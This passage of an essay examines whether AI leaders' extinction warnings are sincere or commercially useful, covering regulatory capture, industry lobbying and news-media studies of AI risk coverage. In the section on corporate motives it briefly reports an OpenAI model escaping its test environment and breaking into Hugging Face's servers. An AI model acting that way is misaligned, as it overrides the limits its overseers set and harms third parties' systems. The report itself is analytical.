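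In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reported him saying that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. OpenAI launched six months later.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) says that the company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Its evidence for Amodei is a conversation on 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, together with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. The edited transcript (MIRI, 2013) supports the claim about Amodei only in part. He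 took the subject seriously, but he argued against Yudkowsky for most of the meeting.

In one of their disagreements, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy because that has so far been its only way to make them smile. Once it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them and no longer tries to make people happy. Amodei objected that such a machine would have "a very brittle model of the world", because anything able to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would understand the difference between happy people and smiling faces, but its programmers, having seen it produce happiness thousands of times, would have wrongly inferred that happiness was its goal.

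Amodei also suggested that an AI's safety might be correlated with whether it works, so many dangerous designs would fail before doing any harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can work without being safe, even though a safe AI has to work. MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting also lists Amodei among those who thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

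Amodei may have found cooperation between AI labs harder to achieve than he expected. By 2017 he was leading a small safety team at OpenAI and worrying about how to get rival organisations to cooperate, as he said in a podcast interview that Alexander quotes. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei left and co-founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. In 2026 he called for companies to coordinate to slow down. He had long been interested in the danger, but his alarm grew over the years, much of it while he was building AI.

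People who fear a technology but build it anyway usually explain that somebody else would otherwise build it first. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in a lawsuit between them, Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2000, but he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. The argument is coherent, but each careful developer who joins also gives the others another competitor to beat. Someone who simply wanted to build AI could make the same argument, so it is hard to tell from Altman's or Musk's words alone how much the fear influenced them.

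### Conversion after success

Hinton gave another reason for building something he feared. After Hinton's keynote speech at the Royal Society meeting in 2015, Khatchadourian overheard him tell Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing what Robert Oppenheimer had said about the atomic bomb.

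Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can do it because its mother is biologically wired to respond, but less intelligent things generally have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton knew about the problem of control before 2023, but he had thought it was further off. In 2015 he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer thought so. His own students, and not only later generations, might now face the danger. Alexander reports that Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%.

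Bengio gave a similar reason for his change. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other researchers had once expected human-level AI to be decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. The simplest explanation for both men's change is that AI systems improved much faster than they had expected. Their security must have helped too. Hinton was 75 and wealthy, and both had won the highest award in their field, so neither needed an employer's approval. But they had been secure for years, so security alone doesn't explain why both spoke out within months of ChatGPT's release.

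Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of new evidence about real systems, whereas Yudkowsky changed his about a machine he had only planned. The new evidence showed how fast AI was advancing, but little about whether a superintelligence would turn against people. Hinton had been pessimistic about that all along, for reasons similar to Bostrom's.

### Why promoters can become warners

Promoters and warners both expect people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves and able to remake the world. They disagree about whether the machines will do what people want. A promoter can therefore become a warner by changing only that belief. Yudkowsky did almost exactly this in 2002. He still expected a program to improve itself rapidly and gain enormous power, but he no longer assumed it would be benevolent.

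Someone who stops believing in AI's benefits and starts fearing its power is like a scientist who promotes a new drug and then learns that it is so potent that a small overdose kills. She can keep most of her lecture, because her expertise still counts and her subject has become more important. If she had learned that the drug does nothing, she would have had to withdraw her claims, and her audience would probably have lost interest.

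At the same Royal Society meeting, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was hopeful, saying his company would first "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else", including disease and poverty. Bostrom's "portal" metaphor also included the danger that humanity might not survive passing through it.

Jaron Lanier, a technology writer who worked at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the whole argument was "really about religion" and that people were turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition. The science writer Philip Ball blames the industry's self-image, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations ordinary people can't understand. On this view, warning that AI is dangerous also flatters the people who build AI.

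These readings help explain why the same people find both stories attractive, but they don't show that the shared premise is false. Rejecting the premise means rejecting the promises along with the warnings, and Ball does so fairly consistently. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he is as scornful of Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade as he is of predictions of extinction. People who accept the premise still need a further argument to conclude that AI is dangerous. Hassabis and Yudkowsky could both cite a system that discovers a new drug as evidence of growing capability.

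### Failed forecasts

In 2016, on stage with Bengio and the computer scientist Rich Sutton, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, noted that nobody on stage objected.

Eight years later, a doctor writing in The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with some scans going unread for months. The doctor knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

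Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which was the worse of the two. Even if a program reads scans better than any doctor, radiologists are still needed if they do other work as well. The same mistake could affect a forecast of extinction, since a machine might beat people on every test and still need their cooperation to act in the world. But if Hinton's present view is right, he has also erred in the other direction, because his forecast of 2070 was much too late.

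Yudkowsky's record has had the closest scrutiny. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected his failed or doubtful forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, published in June 2022. Three of them bear most directly on his later warnings:

- In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010.
- In 2001 his institute expected its AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
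- In 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself. He thought it plausible that economic output would then grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 20 in not much more than a week.

The first forecast is the most damaging because he predicted then, as he does now, that a new technology would very probably kill everyone soon. He was about twenty, though, and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The institute called its dates "only a guess". Youth is less of an excuse for the 2008 forecast. Companies have made AI more capable largely by spending enormous sums on computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would have suggested.

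Garfinkel admitted that he had deliberately chosen examples that reflected badly on Yudkowsky, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also thought that the risk deserved very serious attention. He concluded that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his confidence no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for as long. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he said that he should have either dropped this claim or defended it more explicitly. The claim still seems about right, since a bad record is a reason not to take someone's word for a probability but does not weaken arguments that others can check.

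Ball goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Testing this would require comparing insiders with outsiders and sceptics, who have also made failed forecasts. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that describing the content of an image would require at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later, according to Khatchadourian, Google announced a system that wrote captions for images. Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw.

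### Testimony against interest

A former promoter's warning about AI can gain credibility if giving it harmed the person. American courts apply similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that harmed the person who made them, though they generally refuse second-hand statements, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Hinton gave up his position at Google and cast doubt on the value of his life's work. Yudkowsky wrote that in his circle nothing lowered a researcher's status more than admitting "I'm not ready to write code". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

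Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, and even Ball accepts that many of the people he criticises are sincere. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, because people also give up money and careers for false beliefs. Warners may also gain something, such as an audience or a new cause.

Altman and Musk gave up much less, since both went on to found AI companies. But Altman could not have invented the danger to promote ChatGPT, because he described it more than seven years before the product existed. The warnings may still have become useful to his company later.

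The seven people's warnings are also not independent of one another. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's book. In the 2013 transcript, Muehlhauser mentions a reading group he was starting for a nearly complete draft of it. Altman ended his second post by thanking people for reading drafts, including Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who were three of the five people at the 2013 meeting. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings come closest to being independent, because their own research had shown them how fast the systems were improving.

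The same test applies to people who reassure the public. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried about extinction, and he runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. His reassurance serves his interests, so it deserves less weight as testimony. But he said much the same years before he founded the company, and he could well be right.

An opponent can find fault with any warner's career. In 2015 Khatchadourian observed that the people who dismissed the danger tended to work in AI, and a critic could object that Bostrom and Musk did not work in the field. By 2026 many of the warners did, and Ball counted that against them. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2013 about whether a machine could understand people very well and still pursue a goal its makers never intended. The answer depends on what training does to such a machine, and researchers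 can investigate that without knowing what either man believed.

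## Do the warnings serve AI companies?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most advanced models were dangerous and asked for regulation and independent testing. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and American elections were a few weeks away. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, asked what the companies had to gain.

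Critics make two main arguments that the warnings serve AI companies. One is that they advertise the product, because a machine that could end humanity must be powerful enough to be worth buying. The other is that they invite regulation that only large companies can afford to follow, which would protect those companies from competitors. People often treat these as the same argument, but only the second predicts that companies will try to get a law passed.

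### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them by presenting them as dangers. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* applies the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. Meta's investors hear that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". Critics who campaign against this supposed power without asking whether it is real repeat the company's sales pitch.

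Vinsel was writing about outsiders who repeat companies' claims, but with extinction warnings, the executives make both the claims and the criticism. Alexander, who rejects the charge that the warnings serve AI companies, says it rests on the idea that a system clever enough to wipe out humanity should also be able to do office work.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops the idea further by distinguishing *deep hype* from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype concerns something people will soon be able to try, so it ends fairly quickly in success or disappointment. Deep hype is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined later date. Hardly anyone can check such a promise now, so attention and investment can continue for years.

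The paper lists nine uncertainties that keep the promise of AGI open. Four concern what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics. Fears of extinction belong to the last two. Belsunces Gonçalves calls them "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow present problems and make technology leaders look like guardians of the future. One of his examples is Worldcoin, an identity and payments project that Altman co-founded. It offers a remedy for problems that Altman's other company is helping to create.

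This explains how the same people can profit from hope and fear at once, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. The paper treats both Altman's calls for regulation and the investor Marc Andreessen's attacks on regulation as evidence for a single political programme. It also places the pause letter after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, but the letter came out almost two months earlier.

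Its central claim also looks weaker now, because some of the promises about AI have turned out to be checkable. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026) described the change since 2024 as one from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Investors therefore now have much better evidence of AI's power than an executive's fears, though this doesn't make extinction likely.

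The warnings haven't scared investors away. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Two months later, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale in history, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. This can't show that the warning helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it.

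Amodei provides better evidence that a reputation for caution benefits a company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often then take an interest in the same practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may well do so. It is also a commercial advantage where companies compete fiercely for researchers. But these recruits are attracted more by the company's caution than by the frightening power of its product.

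In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The redactions count against the simple view that AI companies use warnings as advertising, because a company that sold its product through fear would presumably publish its most frightening evidence. They also leave outsiders unable to check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

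Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, argues that the warnings also serve to shift blame. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ahmadzai thinks talk of AI "going rogue" makes such a failure look like the act of an unpredictable person, even though humans chose the test, the goals and the safeguards.

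This is a fair complaint about language. But if companies gave warnings to escape blame, they would also want protection from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against such protection. He wants existing liability to remain, even for companies that comply with a new AI law. He does want liability to depend on fault, so a company that took reasonable care could still avoid paying for an accident.

### Rules that only large companies can meet

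*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of regulation to suit the firms it should restrain. Suppose a law required a $5 million safety audit before the release of any AI model. Anthropic could easily afford the audit, while a start-up with ten employees might have to close. A law could also make developers responsible for whatever people do with their models. That would be especially hard on developers who let anyone download and modify a model, since they can't control how people use it afterwards.

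In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that large companies were promoting the fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, similarly argues that AI firms use unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Ng and LeCun have interests of their own, since Ng invests in AI start-ups and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun spoke.

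A 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety may be an unusually easy subject for AI companies to capture, according to Longterm Wiki. Officials would depend heavily on the companies for access to the models and for people who understand them.

If the companies that warn of extinction are seeking regulatory capture, they should be lobbying for binding rules. OpenAI's record is mostly evidence against that aim. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. But the year before, according to documents obtained by *Time* magazine, OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought stricter duties. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the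 Act, but he took this back within days.

OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In 2025 it did not endorse the milder SB 53, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped set up Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation.

Anthropic has been more supportive of regulation. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047 and then told California's governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, has fought regulation harder than either. Platformer reports that the company created four political committees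 to oppose state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

OpenAI's record is poor evidence of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted the law to protect it from competitors would not keep resisting laws. The record does raise the suspicion that the company's leaders support regulation in principle but oppose specific laws. An executive can earn credit for requesting a law at a televised hearing while lobbyists work on the details in private. OpenAI's preference for national rules could explain its position in California, but not its lobbying in Brussels.

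Anthropic's record fits the charge of regulatory capture better, because it warned and also supported binding rules. Yet both Californian bills largely spared small companies. SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither would have had much direct effect on a ten-person start-up, though SB 1047 would have hurt start-ups that relied on Meta's free models if it had led Meta to stop releasing them. Anthropic was already publishing much of what SB 53 requires, so the law was less of a burden for it than for any large rival that wasn't. Amodei could sincerely want competitors to adopt Anthropic's standards and also benefit when the law forces them to.

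David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* (2025) argues that a subtle capture strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. The reporter had heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech and thought it was a genuine account of his doubts.

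Anthropic's position on state laws also weakens Sacks's argument. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and he wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas. A company hoping to capture regulation would usually find one federal regulator easier to deal with than fifty states.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that dominant firms gain immunity from antitrust and privacy rules by posing as the only credible guardians of safety. He names no firm that has obtained such immunity. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. In his second essay, Amodei asked for more. According to Mowshowitz, he proposed five elements for federal legislation, including outside evaluators with the same access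 as employees and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz welcomed much of this but still thought Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander called all these stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons:

1. **Experts outside the big companies are just as worried.** He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also points to people who left the companies and went on warning, such as Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit.
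2. **The leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.** This is true of Altman but only partly true of Amodei, who argued mostly as a sceptic in 2013.
3. **The plots would be "incredibly dumb".** A company that exaggerated the danger would be acting against its own interests.

The survey is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the fear. It does not show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because Alexander gives no matching figure for company employees. A company can also use a fear it did not create. When doctors with no ties to a vaccine manufacturer correctly warn that influenza is dangerous, the manufacturer will still sell more vaccine by repeating the warning, and it can choose when to repeat it and to whom.

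The third reason is a strong argument against a deliberate hoax, because someone inventing a sales pitch could have found one with fewer risks for the company. Extinction warnings invite regulation of the company's own products and may frighten customers. They have also annoyed President Trump, who called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. They could also weaken a company's defense in court. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and an executive who has publicly predicted such an accident can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

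But this reason only counts against the idea that the warnings are a deliberate plan. An executive may give a warning because he believes it, discover that it attracts recruits and attention, and give it more often. The company then benefits even though he never decided to deceive anyone.

Alexander also cares which companies win. Later that month he published *Against SURA*, whose title refers to the view that worried companies and employees should "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness". He writes that a worldwide pause offers the best chance of survival. If that fails, he wants the companies that take AI safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research before releasing a superintelligence. He is therefore defending companies whose success could matter a great deal to his second-best plan, though that doesn't make his evidence wrong.

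### Sincere belief and commercial benefit

Buterin, whose gift made the Future of Life Institute rich, wrote his essay as a reply to *Against SURA*. He compared Alexander's second-best plan with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted to dominate. Alexander's plan was wise and careful in tone, but Buterin thought that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it quickly before worse people do. The comparison leaves out the worldwide pause that Alexander would prefer. But it seems right about what a company does while there is no pause, because sincere fear can justify the same hiring, spending and speed as ambition.

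The market also favours people who hold this combination of beliefs. Someone who fears AI and concludes that nobody should build it will not found an AI company, while someone who concludes that careful people must build it first can raise billions of dollars, and then has investors who expect a return. So even if every founder is honest, those who stay in charge of large AI companies will mostly be people whose fears are compatible with continuing to build AI.

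Warnings of extinction can help AI companies even if nobody designed them to. If the danger is a reckless developer somewhere else, the natural remedy is to put AI in the hands of a few trusted developers. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. That could happen even if the fear were justified. Other remedies, such as a ban on superintelligence, would hurt the companies badly, so whether they benefit depends on which remedy people attach to the warning.

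Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI. Her claim is about public attention, so the companies' motives can't show whether it is true.

### The companies propose limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

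They suggested *perplexity* as a shared measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it typically gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and it is about as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely words.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure in an article the week before and published OpenAI's scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the same measure on a logarithmic scale, and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw problems with using it as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in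 which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for things like solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore stay below the limit and still make its model more capable by doing more reinforcement learning.

These proposals don't look like the capture that Ng described. A limit on the most capable models would not restrict small companies, and it would give those behind the leaders time to catch up. It could still benefit the leaders, since none would have to fear another pulling far ahead. In most industries, an agreement among the largest producers to hold back would be called a cartel, and the AI companies would be asking the public to trust that theirs was for safety.

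So far the proposal has required little sacrifice from OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models that September is better evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it followed an AI agent's escape, so it was partly a response to the company's own failure. Both companies did publish figures that AI developers rarely share.

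### Campaigners against Anthropic

By then the campaigners were in open conflict with Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's share sale, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center had also published the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, weakening its safety pledges, and using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

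More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who want to prohibit superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition "rare". Some signatories have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes freely available models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

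The campaigners attacked Anthropic shortly before its share sale, which they would be unlikely to do if they were simply a front for the companies. OpenAI had already treated some of them as opponents in 2025, when it sent subpoenas to safety non-profits, including Encode, which campaigns for responsible AI.

But the statement repeats both charges against the companies, accusing Anthropic of using safety to attract investors and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Many of the people making these accusations believe that AI really could escape human control. The statement doesn't name any regulation it considers self-serving, though, and the Californian bills that Anthropic came to support are weak examples, because their main burdens fell on Anthropic and companies of its size.

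## How do news media report the claim?

Until late 2024, extinction made up only a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the widest count, covering English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the harms in each article and sort them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 7.2% described an existential one. An article could fall into more than one of the six categories the researchers analysed.

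| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election disinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Breaches of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, fake sexual images |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

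That 7.2% is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. Discrimination, one part of the legal category, appeared in nearly twice as many articles.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the complaint that talk of doom keeps present harms out of the news. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Lennard's case is stronger on data centres, since environmental harm appeared in only about a quarter as many articles as existential risk, but that doesn't show that coverage of existential risk displaced coverage of environmental harm.

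The count gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story and doesn't separate articles that endorse the fear from articles that only report it. The researchers also classified 1,060 harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category, so the 7.2% is approximate.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles against 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study by the same team of 12,385 articles from six countries, looked more closely at American outlets. It used a list of risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has no separate category for extinction. The nearest category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20% of American articles. Under that category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about machines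 that might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with crude safeguards that are easy to break. Treating the 20% as a measure of extinction coverage would therefore greatly overestimate it.

By September 2026 the American left was openly divided over AI risk. On the day The Intercept published Lennard's article, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in which Futrelle told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

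### More warnings after ChatGPT

Most studies of AI news from before ChatGPT found a positive tone overall, although concern about losing control of AI had been growing in The New York Times for years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines how coverage changed after the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022, using 5,846 articles from the six months before and after it on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites.

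They used frame semantics, a method in which software labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and who plays which part in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the situation is a warning, the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. These labels are much narrower than the frame of a whole story. The software applied about 420,000 labels to 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

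After the launch, the "warning" label became three times as common relative to the others. The share of articles with language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people coded 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

Much of that increase came from mentions of specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of the sentences that mentioned broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. One reader may take a phrase like "the dangers of AI" to mean extinction and another may take it to mean losing a job, so it's hard to say how much of this language concerned extinction.

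The sites' coverage of AI rose more than sixfold, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, while the share of articles with language of danger rose by only about a fifth. A regular reader would have seen many more warnings in 2023 mainly because there was much more news about AI. The data stop on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so they include coverage of the pause letter but almost none of the extinction statement.

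### Is North American news unusually worried?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared AI coverage by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models for the moral of each of 8,924 articles from January 2022 to September 2024, first in a sentence and then in two or three keywords. North American stories stood out for keywords such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed". Stories from the other regions more often had morals about development, prosperity or cooperation.

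This could mean that North American journalists are especially worried about AI, or just that they write more negative news in general. To find out, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles on other subjects that mentioned AI or matched the search by accident. About 33% of the North American AI articles were negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%.

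North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. The adjusted figure probably understates the concern about AI, because describing a danger from AI can itself make an article negative, and the adjustment removes that effect too. The comparison with other news doesn't have this problem, and its result is in the same direction.

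The keywords show that much of this caution had little to do with extinction. They include "greed" and "exploitation", which are accusations against companies, and a story about a biased hiring program would also count as cautionary. Still, Americans who read only American news could easily mistake its caution for the world's opinion of AI.

### A test of the panic hypothesis

Dubèl and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether coverage of this kind turns into a panic, in their Dutch study of ChatGPT. They looked for three signs of a developing panic from January to October 2023: growing attention to ChatGPT, a darker tone in the coverage, and increasing negativity among people who saw more negative coverage.

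News attention rose at first and then declined. The average tone stayed stable, while the proportion of negative sentences fell and the proportion of neutral ones rose. The share of survey respondents who had heard of ChatGPT grew from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. Those who had heard of it rated its effect on society from 1 (making it worse) to 7 (making it better). The average rating was mildly pessimistic throughout, at 3.58 at the start, 3.32 in the spring and 3.59 in the autumn.

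Exposure to news helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. The researchers' model predicted that 54% of people with fairly high news exposure would learn of it between one survey and the next, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But the tone of the articles made no detectable difference to people's opinions of ChatGPT. This fits agenda-setting, the theory that news influences which topics people think about more than their opinions on them.

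The researchers suggested three reasons why no panic appeared. ChatGPT seemed likely to affect skilled workers, whereas earlier panics had usually concerned children and other vulnerable groups. Journalists and governments might have learned to handle new technology more calmly. Or the panic might not have happened yet, which ten months of data can't rule out.

The study is much weaker evidence about fear of extinction. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out during those ten months, but a Dutch newspaper's quotation of Hinton on the end of humanity affected the score only if ChatGPT appeared in the same sentence. The respondents came from an online panel in one country, and the researchers thought such panels might attract people more open to technology. Because no panic appeared, the study also could not test whether the press can drive one.

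Ryazanov and colleagues found a jump in warnings when they compared news about AI before and after ChatGPT's launch. The Dutch results are compatible with that jump, because the Dutch data begin about a month after the launch. Coverage could have become more alarming at the launch and then settled down.

### Who counts as an expert?

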